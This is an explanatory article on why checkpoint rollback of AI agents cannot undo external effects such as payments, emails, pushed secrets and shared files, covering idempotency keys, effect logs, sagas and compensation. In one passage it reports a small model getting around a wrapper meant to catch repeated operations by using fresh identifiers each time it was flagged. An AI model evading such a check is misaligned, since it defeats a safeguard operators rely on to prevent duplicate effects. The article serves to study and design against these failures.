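# What rollback cannot undo: external effects of AI agent actions

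## What does a checkpoint restore, and what does it leave unchanged?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Each request it makes to a program or service, such as to write a file or charge a card, is a tool call. The model receives the result as text and picks its next action, repeating this until the task ends.

Long runs often go wrong partway through, and starting over is wasteful, so developers have given agents checkpoints, an old safeguard in computing. A checkpoint is a saved copy of selected state that the agent can return to later. Engineers usually call a checkpoint of a whole disk or machine a snapshot. Returning to the saved state is called rollback, restore or rewind. People often need rollback. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents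 had reversed something an agent did.

Every checkpoint captures some state and leaves out the rest, and the line between the two is its recovery boundary. An external effect is a lasting change that an action makes outside that boundary, such as an email in a customer's inbox or money in a supplier's account. An edited file can be inside or outside the boundary, depending on the tool.

### Three recovery boundaries

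Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that can checkpoint agents and sorted them by what each one mainly restores: the agent framework's state, the workspace files, or an entire machine.

The framework is the program that runs the loop around the model. Its state includes the conversation so far, intermediate results and the steps still to come. A language model keeps nothing between calls and works only from the text it receives, so this state is in effect the agent's memory of the job. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, arranges a job as a graph of nodes, each of which may call the model or a tool. It runs them in "super-steps", each covering all the nodes due at that moment. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves the state at every super-step boundary, so a graph with two nodes in a row yields four checkpoints: an empty one, one holding the user's input,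 and one after each node. A setting controls when LangGraph writes each checkpoint to storage. In "sync" mode, it writes the checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing the checkpoint in a crash. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run stops, so a crash midway leaves nothing to recover.

When a developer restores a checkpoint, LangGraph skips the nodes before it, whose results it already has, and runs the later ones again. LangChain warns that model calls and requests to outside services in those later nodes "fire again and may return different results".

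CrewAI, a framework that splits a job into tasks for a "crew" of agents, saves checkpoints less often. By default, it writes one after each finished task, containing the configuration, the agents' memory, task progress, outputs and the history of events. Restoring a checkpoint rebuilds this state and skips the completed tasks. Developers can choose to save a checkpoint after every model call instead, but this creates many more files. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the failure and continues, so the newest checkpoint may be older than the operator thinks. In both frameworks, restoring a checkpoint does not undo the agents' edits to files.

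Coding agents mostly checkpoint the workspace, meaning the project's files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, and Cline, a coding agent that runs in a programmer's editor, both do this with a shadow Git repository. Git is the program most developers use to record versions of their files. A shadow repository is a second, hidden repository that records the same files without changing the project's own history.

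By default, Cline commits the current files to its shadow repository after each tool use, including files that the user's own Git does not track. The user can then restore the files, the task history, or both. Hermes takes a snapshot just before it edits a file or runs a listed destructive command, at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation. This feature is off by default, partly because most users never use it, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. The `/rollback` command restores files that Hermes changed, except any the user has edited since, and normally removes the latest turn of the conversation. A user who goes back several turns can therefore end up with old files and a newer conversation, a mismatch that Wu and colleagues found in their tests.

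Even inside the project, Hermes checkpoints omit files larger than 10 MB and the uncommitted contents of any nested repository. They also exclude running programs and installed software. When the agent runs its commands inside a container, Hermes takes no checkpoints there.

The broadest checkpoints cover the whole machine. E2B rents out isolated cloud machines, called sandboxes, for agents to work in. When a developer calls `create_snapshot()`, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox while it copies the disk and memory, including running programs. Restoring the snapshot starts a new sandbox from the copy rather than rewinding the original, and one snapshot can start several sandboxes. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter option that saves only the disk when a sandbox pauses, so the machine reboots on resuming and loses whatever was in memory. Taking a full snapshot also drops every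 active network connection, and E2B tells developers to make sure their programs can reconnect. The snapshot does not include the servers at the other end of those connections.

### The state after a rollback

Wu and colleagues put the result of a rollback into a formula. They treat the agent system as a set $\mathcal{P}$ of components $P_1, \dots, P_n$, such as the conversation, a subagent, a running tool or the project files. Each component changes at its own pace. $K$ is the set of components that the checkpoint covers, in other words the recovery boundary, and $C_K$ is the saved copy of their states. Let $R$ stand for the states of all the components outside $K$, $W$ for the outside world and $t_r$ for the time of the rollback. In slightly condensed notation, the agent then resumes from

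$$X = (C_K,\; R,\; W^{t_r})$$

Restoring a checkpoint returns the components it covers to their saved state and leaves the outside world as it is. A component the checkpoint doesn't cover may keep its current state, restart from an earlier one, or be restored from another source. The resulting combination of states may never have existed at any point in the original run.

A snapshot that captures more components makes $K$ larger. Once $K$ covers every component, $R$ is empty, and the agent resumes with all of its own state from the checkpoint and $W^{t_r}$ from the present. No snapshot can restore $W$, because $K$ contains only components of the agent system and $W$ is by definition everything else. E2B's snapshots behaved this way in the tests in *Safe to Resume?*, producing no failures from missing or inconsistent internal state, while failures involving the outside world still occurred.

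An operator can partly choose where the agent system ends. A company that owns a test database can snapshot it along with the agent, which moves the database out of $W$ and into $\mathcal{P}$. This works well for systems the company controls and nobody else is using. Restoring a live sales database this way would erase every order customers had placed since the checkpoint. The company cannot snapshot its supplier's bank account.

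*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, considers distributed systems in which programs cooperate by sending each other messages. If a program goes back to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message must go back as well. Otherwise the combined records show a message that was received but never sent, which cannot happen in a correct run. Within one system, the recovery software can force the receiver back, and then any program that heard from the receiver, sometimes all the way to the start of the computation (the domino effect). The software cannot do this to people outside the system, such as a customer who has opened an email.

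### A billing agent between 10:00 and 10:10

Suppose a company runs a billing agent on a machine whose snapshots cover both disk and memory. The operator takes a checkpoint at 10:00. The agent edits some files and uploads the changes to a code-hosting service as a commit. The commit contains a secret key that gives programs access to one of the company's accounts. The agent then pays a $500 invoice, emails 1,200 customers and shares a spreadsheet of personal data through an online file service. At 10:10 the operator notices something is wrong and rolls the machine back.

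| Time | Action | What the rollback returns | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Edits billing files | The files as they were at 10:00 | Nothing outside the machine |
| 10:03 | Pushes a commit containing a key | The local repository, without the commit | The commit on the hosting service, with a key that still works |
| 10:05 | Pays a $500 invoice | The agent's records, with the invoice unpaid | The payment, complete or on its way to the supplier |
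| 10:07 | Emails 1,200 customers | The agent's records, with no email sent | The messages on the customers' mail servers |
| 10:08 | Shares a spreadsheet of personal data | The conversation as it was before the sharing | The access permission, and any copies people have downloaded |

A narrower checkpoint would restore less. LangGraph alone would restore the conversation to its 10:00 state but leave the files as edited. Hermes or Cline would restore the files, but neither modifies the project's own Git repository, so the local copy of the commit would remain. None of these tools would change the pushed commit, the payment, the emails or the shared spreadsheet.

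The company's records now disagree with the world in the way Elnozahy and colleagues describe, because 1,200 mail accounts hold a message that, according to the agent's restored state, nobody sent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, argues that an agent must account for such external commitments even though they are not part of its memory, because someone has to be able to trace each one to the internal state that authorized it. In the billing case, the rollback removed that state, so the restored machine has no record of why $500 left the account unless a log elsewhere recorded the payment.

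### The output commit problem

Engineers ran into this difficulty decades before language models. Elnozahy and colleagues note that a printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed to a customer. Their survey models the outside world as a process that exchanges messages with the system but cannot roll back or take part in recovery. Before sending output to that process, the system must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which they credit to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit agent checkpoints, identifies agents' inability to undo external effects as a case of this problem.

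Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives an example involving a printer. One program acts on a message before it has been saved to permanent storage, then sends a result to a second program, which uses the result to compose text for the printer. The second program has logged everything it received, but the text must still wait. If the first program crashed now, it would lose its unlogged message, and the printed page would depend on an event that the recovered system had no record of.

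To catch such cases, every message between programs carries a list of the inputs it depends on, across the whole system. Each program also keeps a second list that tracks how much every program has logged. The text goes to the printer once the logging list has caught up with the dependency list at every entry. Meanwhile, the programs keep computing and sending each other messages, which is why the patent calls the method optimistic. Only output to devices that cannot roll back has to wait. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore judge recovery methods partly by how long output is delayed after a program issues it.

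This solution suits agents badly. The older methods recover a crashed program by replaying its logged inputs, which works only if the program does exactly what it did before, and a language model generally won't. In the *ACRFence* experiments, restored agents made different tool calls than they had the first time. The problem is partly one of design, since a framework could log the model's replies and reuse them, but LangGraph's replay calls the model again.

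The reason for rolling back is also different, and this seems the harder difficulty. The classic methods deal with crashes by returning the system to where it was, which is possible once the necessary records are on disk. The operator of the billing agent wants to throw the work away because it was wrong. Writing the agent's state to disk at 10:07, just before the emails left, would have guarded against a power cut, but the operator could still have decided three minutes later that the state was a mistake. For an agent, then, whether a state "will never be rolled back" depends on somebody having checked the work, which can take hours, while a disk write takes milliseconds.

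### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

Releasing output too early matters more for some outputs than for others. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, drew an early version of this distinction for databases. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. Gray called an action unprotected if nobody needs to undo it when the transaction fails, as with a change to a temporary file. Ordinary database updates are protected, which means the system can and must undo them if the transaction fails. Gray's third category, real actions, covers those that no system can undo, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing.

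In Gray's model, the real actions of a failed transaction never become visible to other transactions. A cash dispenser must therefore hold the money until the transaction is certain to succeed, as the output commit rule also requires. An agent that calls a payment service directly has no built-in point at which success is certain.

After a transaction has succeeded, the only way to change its effects is to run another one. If an employer has underpaid someone, it makes a further payment for the difference. Gray called transactions meant to offset earlier ones compensating transactions. He compared them to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an entry but add a correcting one, so that the books keep a complete history.

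External effects of agents fall into three classes along similar lines:

- A **reversible** effect is one that a later action can remove completely, leaving the outside world as it would have been.
- A **compensatable** effect stays on the record, but a new action can offset it.
- An **irreversible** effect is one that no later action can remove or adequately offset.

The $500 payment is compensatable. A refund returns the money, though both transfers remain in the bank's books. The emails are irreversible once customers have read them, and a correction only adds a second message. The commit had more than one class of effect. The company can replace the key, which makes the old key useless, but it cannot undo anything a stranger did with it before then.

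Whether an action can be undone depends as much on timing as on the kind of action. If the company withdraws access to the spreadsheet at 10:09 and nobody has opened it, the sharing was reversible. If one person downloaded it at 10:08, the company can still withdraw access, but the disclosure is permanent. A developer who labels the file-sharing tool "reversible" in advance will therefore be right about some calls and wrong about others. The agent's own state may not show which calls were reversible, either before or after a rollback, because that information is in the file service's access log.

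## Why does a rolled-back agent repeat or lose track of its own actions?

A rollback removes the agent's record of whatever it did after the checkpoint, and the model has no other information about those actions. If the agent paid an invoice and the rollback removed the confirmation, the invoice looks unpaid, so paying it again seems like the sensible next step.

Wu and colleagues call this failure an unrecorded external effect. The restored agent may repeat the action, which replays the effect. The first effect may also become orphaned, meaning the agent's state no longer refers to it, so the agent cannot confirm or cancel it.

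A rolled-back agent can repeat an action and lose track of the first result. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent is replacing a cloud credential, a key that lets programs use a company's cloud account. It asks the provider for a new key and intends to record the new key's identifier before revoking the old key. The provider creates key $k_1$, but the agent fails before recording it. After the rollback, the agent asks again and receives $k_2$. It then manages only $k_2$, while $k_1$ stays active and untracked. The spare key can go unnoticed for years, whereas a supplier who has been paid twice may well mention it.

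An effect can also become orphaned when the agent doesn't repeat the action. If the operator of the billing agent corrects its instructions after the rollback, the agent won't share the spreadsheet of personal data again, but it also has no reason to withdraw the access it gave at 10:08.

An agent also does worse on the rest of its task when its record disagrees with the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it changed an app's database, edited the app's reply to report either success or failure, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the change in place, the models completed 49% of tasks when the reply reported success and 38% when it reported failure. A rolled-back agent has no reply rather than a false one,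 but like the models shown a false failure report, it works from a history in which the change never happened.

### How idempotency keys work

Networks lose replies, so payment companies had to deal with repeated requests long before agents. Their usual protection is the idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service carries out repeated copies only once. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, part of the payment company's developer documentation, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

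1. The client program generates a key, usually a long random string, and sends it with a request to charge a card.
2. Stripe makes the charge and saves its response under that key.
3. The connection drops before the response arrives, so the client cannot tell whether the charge went through.
4. The client sends the same request with the same key. Stripe finds the key and returns the saved response without charging the card again.

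If the second request has the same key but different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error. In version 1 of Stripe's API, a key may be removed once it is 24 hours old, and Stripe then treats a request that reuses it as new. Keys therefore prevent duplicates well when an agent retries a minute after a lost reply, but less well after a rollback to last week's checkpoint.

Agents with their history intact use these keys well. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services that sometimes failed to reply or processed a request late. When every service accepted keys, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried while the first request was still on its way, they reused the original key in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. They made up a new key in two other retries, and both produced a duplicate.

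Those agents could look up the key they had used, but a rollback to a point before the request removes the key.

### A transfer made twice

*ACRFence* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent's framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer. The agent then generates a random reference, which the bank uses as an idempotency key, and sends the money. Next it asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference.

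| Moment | Agent's state | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Transfer still to do | No transfer |
| First transfer | Transfer done, reference A | $500 under reference A |
| Crash and restore | Transfer still to do | $500 under reference A |
| Second transfer | Transfer done, reference B | $500 under each of A and B |

Bob ends up with $1,000, but the agent's state shows only one $500 transfer. The bank's duplicate check worked as designed. Each transfer looks normal in the bank's records because each has its own reference.

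The researchers reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to simulated services, including a bank. Duplicates occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The researchers study this as a security problem, but a crash at the wrong moment is enough to cause it.

Ten runs on one fairly small model show that the failure happens, but they don't show how often it would happen in real use. The random reference also explains much of the result, since an ordinary program that generated a new reference after each restore would pay twice too. Engineers prevent this in ordinary programs by saving the random value before using it, so that the restarted program sends an identical request.

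A language model makes this harder because the rest of the request can change too. After a restore, the model may word the payment description differently or fill in a field it left blank the first time. Developers can lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, but the output can vary even at zero. *ACRFence* attributes this to rounding differences in the arithmetic of graphics chips. A service that compares the two requests may therefore find that they differ, even though the agent had the same purpose both times.

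### Repeated actions in existing frameworks

The *ACRFence* survey of 12 agent frameworks and products lists more than 40 reported issues with repeated actions, including CrewAI resending emails and n8n, a workflow automation tool, charging customers repeatedly. None of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Some of the reports concern ordinary retries or runs that started twice, so the total does not measure how often rollback is the cause.

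Controlled tests give more direct evidence that the frameworks are a cause. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five of them, mostly with plain Python steps in place of a model, and checked the effects against records kept outside the framework. In one test, Khan killed a LangGraph 1.2.9 process after the framework had saved a completed step's result to disk. When restarted, LangGraph ran the step again, although according to its documentation saved results prevent this.

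CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated a completed step in a "flow" (a workflow built from program steps), although its documentation says that restoring a checkpoint will not rerun completed work. CrewAI had rebuilt the flow's state from its initial values, so the final state looked the same as it would after one clean run. Only the count kept outside the agent showed that the effect had happened twice.

No model chose the actions in these tests, so there are two separate problems: the framework runs a step again, and the model then writes the request in a form the service does not recognize as a repeat.

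Khan ran a similar workload on DBOS, a workflow engine that saves each step's result and reuses it during recovery instead of running the step again. After Khan killed the process and DBOS recovered, each completed step had taken effect exactly once. Reusing saved results helps after a crash, but not when the operator wants to discard them.

### How often rollback causes this

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B) and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 executions. They found unrecorded external effects in 40 executions (2.3%). A manual check suggested that the automated analysis had missed about one in ten such cases, so the true number would be closer to 44.

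The figure is low mainly because most of the tasks involved local files, system settings, databases or a simulated household, and few made a lasting change through an outside service. A billing agent makes such changes routinely. In 67.7% of the executions, rerunning the agent from the same checkpoint gave a result that differed in some way that mattered to the task. An agent that pays invoices and varies this much on replay would probably send requests that a bank cannot match to the earlier ones.

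Agents seem to do worse the more often they write to services. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded AppWorld runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. These agents saw the error, rewrote the code and continued with their history intact, without being rolled back. The recovery did further harm in an estimated 24.6% of cases. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample repeated an effect, and the rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

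The two percentages have different denominators. Wu and colleagues counted all executions, while Trofimov and Novikov counted only those that had already failed partway through a series of changes. Nearly all the confirmed cases in the second study were shopping tasks, and few involved models from 2026, so a quarter is not a good estimate for current agents in general. Still, the second study suggests that 2.3% is far too low for agents whose work consists of outside actions. There is little other research, and Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed.

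### Saving before acting, or after

One remedy is to save a checkpoint immediately before or after each outside action. Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 workflows, each of which made a payment, sent a message, or created or changed a resource. They built two versions of each workflow, one in which the agent acted and then saved a checkpoint marking the action as done, and one in which it saved that checkpoint before acting. They caused a failure between the two steps, restored the latest checkpoint, and counted the cases in which the agent repeated an action that had happened or skipped one that had not.

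| Order | Payments (30) | Messages (31) | Resource changes (35) | All (96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then save | 28 | 29 | 33 | 90 |
| Save, then act | 29 | 30 | 34 | 93 |

The researchers placed every failure exactly in the gap, so these numbers, including the 94% duplicate rate, apply only to crashes that land there.

Neither order of acting and saving is safe, because the two steps change separate systems and the agent can crash between them. If the agent pays first, a crash leaves a payment with no record, and the agent pays again. If it saves first, a crash leaves a record of a payment that never took place, and the supplier goes unpaid. Moving the two steps closer together makes such a crash less likely but still possible. Saving "about to pay" before the payment and "paid" after it doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that restarts and finds only "about to pay" cannot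 tell whether it crashed before or after paying.

Developers can still choose whether an agent risks skipping an action or repeating it. Skipping a reminder email is probably better than sending it to 1,200 people twice. But a false record of success can make an agent less likely to complete its task. When Pakhomov and colleagues left a change out of the database and had the app report success anyway, the models completed 28% of tasks, compared with 45% when the app correctly reported failure.

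The order makes no difference in a deliberate rollback to a point before the payment, because the restored checkpoint is older than both steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers need support outside the checkpoint, such as transactions that include the service, idempotency guarantees, or a lasting record of effects.

### Choosing a key that survives the rollback

An idempotency key helps after a rollback only if the restored agent sends the same one again, and models don't do this reliably. Trofimov and Novikov ran a pilot in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had to label each operation with an identifier so that a wrapper program could catch repeats. Between 5 and 7 of the 17 recoveries were harmful, whether or not the wrapper enforced the rule, because the model kept giving new identifiers to the same operation. In another test, with identifiers set in advance, the wrapper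 flagged three repeats, and each time the model got around it by using a new identifier. The pilot is tiny, but Trofimov and Novikov also cite an earlier study, *Rubicon*, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries from injected crashes.

The software around the model could compute the key instead, for example from the tool's name and the details of the request. Trofimov and Novikov checked this approach against the 30 harmful recoveries they had found. The keys would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of them, depending on how strictly the software compared the details. The keys would have missed repeats in which the model had altered something, such as when it saved copies of one address under new names.

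In 30 of the recorded episodes, they would also have matched changes that the task required. For instance, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart sometimes needed to add the same product again. The same problem arises with payments, since two genuine $500 invoices from one supplier can produce identical requests.

A developer can avoid both problems by naming the key after the business event. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a paper on the controls in agent frameworks, gives the example `refund:{order_id}`. The order number was in the task before the checkpoint, so the software can build the same key after a rollback, whatever the model writes in the rest of the request. If the model changes the description of a payment, Stripe returns an error because the details no longer match the original request, and the customer doesn't pay twice. A developer who mistakenly gives two different refunds the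 same key will see the second one refused, which is easier to notice than a duplicate that produces no error.

This looks like the best arrangement for payments, but the developer has to foresee each kind of action, and the service has to accept keys, which many don't. Li simulated six services modeled on common real ones, including mail, but only billing and one of the social networks originally accepted keys.

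### An effect log outside the checkpoint

For services without keys, the software around the agent has to recognize repeated calls. *ACRFence* proposes placing a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible tool call. The log must be stored outside the state being rolled back, so that a rollback doesn't change it. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the logged ones. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as request numbers and times, and compares those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

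If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the program returns the logged response instead of running the call again. The researchers call this replay, though it repeats only the response and not the effect. In the example of the transfer to Bob, the agent would receive the first transfer's confirmation, and no more money would move. If the purpose is different, the program blocks the call, shows the earlier log entry, and requires an explicit fork, which is a new branch of the run with its own identifier.

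The fork rule covers the case where an operator rolled back to do something different, but it does not undo the earlier effect. If the agent first paid the wrong supplier, a fork lets it pay the right one, and the company still has to recover the first payment.

The researchers did not implement the proposal, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call. A second genuine transfer of $500 to Bob would be hard to judge because its amount and recipient match the first. The researchers also intend the log to catch approvals that have already been used, since a rollback can restore a single-use approval and let it work again unless the service records its use.

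Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built and tested a system that logs actions, though for crashes and repeated requests rather than deliberate rollbacks. The system writes a log entry before each action and completes it afterward, and the simulated service it acts on recognizes repeated keys. In 200 trials, the full system repeated no effects, while simpler versions without these protections repeated 117.

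Xu then removed the log and left the service's duplicate check in place. The system still repeated no effects, but all 170 in the relevant trials were orphaned, compared with none of 170 in the full system. This is partly because Xu counts an effect as orphaned when the log has no finished entry for it. The comparison is still useful because it separates preventing repeated actions from keeping track of completed ones. For example, an idempotency key can prevent a duplicate payment, but the company needs a log to find the original payment.

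The log was not enough when a crash came after the effect but before the system had completed the log entry. Even with the log and the duplicate check both working, all 100 of these outcomes remained ambiguous if the system could not query the service about what had happened.

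## What does a corrective action achieve when the original cannot be undone?

When a rollback leaves a payment or a booking in place, the company usually has to offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund or a cancellation. Like any other action, this can fail, and other people can see it. It also applies to current conditions, which may have changed since the mistake.

### Sagas

The idea in its usual form comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*. They wanted a better way to handle database transactions that last for hours or days. A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction finishes, so a long one can hold up everybody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem split the long transaction into a series of short ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, each of which finishes and releases its records. They called the series a saga. The programmer writes a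 compensation $C_i$ for every step $T_i$ except the last, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The car booking needs no compensation because it is the last step, and the saga is over once it succeeds.

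The compensations run in reverse because later steps may rely on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace's *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* describes an online bookshop that lowers its stock count, packs the order while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop unpacks the books and refunds the customer before raising the stock count again. If it raised the count first and the unpacking then failed, it would be offering books that were still in a parcel.

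A compensation reverses a step's effect, which can differ from restoring the old data. Suppose an agent books a seat on a flight with 40 seats taken, and other customers book 14 more before the agent cancels. The compensation subtracts one from the current count of 55, leaving 54. Restoring the original 40 would drop the other customers' bookings from the count.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a test that produced this kind of loss in SQLite, a small database program. An agent's tool created a table, another user added a row, and the researchers then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the other user's row was gone. In another test, deleting the new table left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created to number the rows. The leftover table is harmless, but even this simple compensation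 didn't restore the earlier state.

### When the compensation fails

If a compensation contains a bug or tries to read a file that no longer exists, the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing a backup version of the compensation or having a programmer repair it by hand, which they admit is inelegant. The saga holds no locks in the meantime, so other users can keep working, but a hotel's cancellation deadline may pass before the repair is finished.

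In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can compensate for their own actions. In the hardest task, an agent had to book flights for three people one at a time, and the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. A LangGraph agent failed in all three runs, even when its prompt told it how to recover. SagaLLM, a system that uses a language model to plan the compensations in advance, succeeded once, though the researchers had to repair its code to run it. Their own system, RAC, succeeded twice. It logs each tool call and runs the compensations itself, so the model doesn't have to track what to cancel.

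These runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed every run. Three runs per system are too few to rank them. Newer models may do better, but canceling two flights is among the simplest compensation tasks.

In RAC's published procedure, the whole rollback ends with an error report if one compensation fails, so the effects of any earlier actions not yet compensated remain.

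A compensation also depends on an accurate record of the original action. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the agent looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

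### A test for a sound compensation

Some actions have no natural reverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one explaining the problem, and sending the bank a stop-payment message for a check. The second letter is a weaker remedy than canceling a seat reservation. Garcia-Molina and Salem also concede that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile.

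Korth, Levy and Silberschatz proposed the test in 1990, and Colombo and Pace describe it in their survey. Let $T$ be a transaction, $C$ its compensation, and $D_T$ the set of other transactions that use values $T$ can change. The compensation is sound if

$$\text{history}(T, C, D_T) \equiv \text{history}(D_T)$$

In other words, the dependent transactions must turn out the same whether $T$ ran and was then compensated or never ran at all.

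If an agent books and then cancels a seat on a half-empty flight, everyone else's bookings go through as they would have anyway, so the compensation is sound. If the agent takes the last seat and the airline turns a customer away before the cancellation, the compensation is not sound, because the seat count is correct again but the customer has bought a ticket from another airline.

Applying the test requires knowing what belongs in $D_T$. A database can work this out for its own transactions because it handles all their reads and writes, but nobody has a list of what belongs in $D_T$ for an email. Colombo and Pace point out that the formal work assumes compensations always succeed, and much of it assumes they are perfect, which they rarely are in practice.

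Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A completed bank transfer usually fails the second condition, and an email that a customer has read fails the third.

### Eight ways for a job to go wrong

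A job can end in a bad state even when every tool call works as designed. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) catalogs eight such anomalies and distinguishes what happened in the world from what the agent's software observed.

| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent repeats a call after getting no reply, and both attempts take effect. |
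| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed call worked and finishes the job without an effect it needed. |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent compensates for a call without knowing whether the call took effect. |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a job, but one of its effects remains. |
| Premature effect | The agent sends an offer letter before the company has approved the hire, and the company then refuses. |
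| Contaminated speculation | The agent sends invitations naming a meeting room, then cancels the room as part of a plan it has dropped. |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same thing independently, and the result depends on whose change comes last. |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an effect, but something an outsider did because of it remains. |

Besides the duplicates and lost records that follow a rollback, this catalog includes other anomalies. Three of these show most clearly what a compensation can't do.

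### A flight left over from a canceled trip

In the first example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip. It cancels the hotel and tries to cancel the flight, which turns out to be non-refundable. The flight is residue, the part of an external effect that remains after every remedy.

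The user has lost €900 because the trip was €100 over budget. Keeping both bookings, or looking for a hotel under €600, would probably have been better. A saga that compensates every step after a failure can therefore cost more than the failure.

The agent could have avoided the problem by asking for both prices before booking anything, or by placing a temporary hold on the hotel. It could also have booked the flight last, since the final step of a saga needs no compensation. But if the hotel were non-refundable too, the agent would have to commit to one booking before it knew whether it could get the other.

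### A refund for a charge that never happened

Suppose an agent charges a customer's card $200 and the connection drops before the reply arrives. This is an unknown outcome, meaning the agent cannot tell whether the request took effect. The customer then cancels the order, so the agent sends a $200 refund to be safe. The refund returns the customer's money if the charge went through, but otherwise the company has given the customer $200.

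Trofimov and Novikov count the refund as an anomaly whether or not the original charge went through, because the agent was guessing either way. They call it an orphaned compensation. "Orphaned" here means that the refund may have no original charge, whereas an orphaned effect is one that the agent has lost track of.

Sagas avoid this problem inside a database. After a crash, the database resolves every pending transaction as finished or canceled before the saga software determines what to compensate. An outside payment service doesn't take part in that process.

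The service can check whether the original charge went through and pay the refund only if it did. But if the charge request is delayed, the service could find no charge and refuse the refund, only for the charge to arrive a minute later. To prevent this, the service would also have to reject the original charge if it arrives after the refund has been refused.

### A supplier who has already acted

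Suppose a company's agent offers to buy 500 metal brackets from a supplier, and the supplier orders steel to make them. The agent then withdraws the offer, and the supplier accepts the withdrawal. The company's records show an offer and a valid cancellation, but the supplier still has the steel.

This is phantom compensation. The steel order is a downstream consequence, something another person or system did in response to the external effect. The agent didn't place the order, so its log has no entry for it and its tools cannot cancel it. The company could pay the supplier for the steel as a second compensation, for a loss the first didn't cover. Gray included legal redress among the ways of adjusting a bad transaction, so the supplier might also demand the payment.

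### How one action sets off others

Downstream consequences can occur without a human decision, because many services react to events automatically. One common mechanism is the webhook, a message that a service sends to another program when a certain event occurs.

When the billing agent pushes its commit at 10:03, for example, the code-hosting service could notify a build server, which compiles, tests and deploys the new version. Suppose that version miscalculates late fees and charges 300 customers before anyone notices. The agent caused these charges with one push and may never have called a payment tool. Reverting the commit starts another build and replaces the faulty program, but the 300 charges remain.

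Other actions can spread in similar ways:

| Agent's action | Automatic reaction | Later consequence | What a correction leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks invoices as overdue | A webhook opens a support ticket for each one | Staff phone the customers | The calls |
| Invites 40 people to a meeting | Their calendars show the time as busy | Some decline other meetings | The declined meetings |
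| Emails a supplier | The supplier's own agent reads the message and orders stock | A third company ships the stock | The shipment, unless somebody stops it |

The correction is also an external effect, so it can set off the same automations as the original action. If the agent emails 1,200 customers and then sends an apology, customers may reply to both messages, and the support system may open a ticket for each reply.

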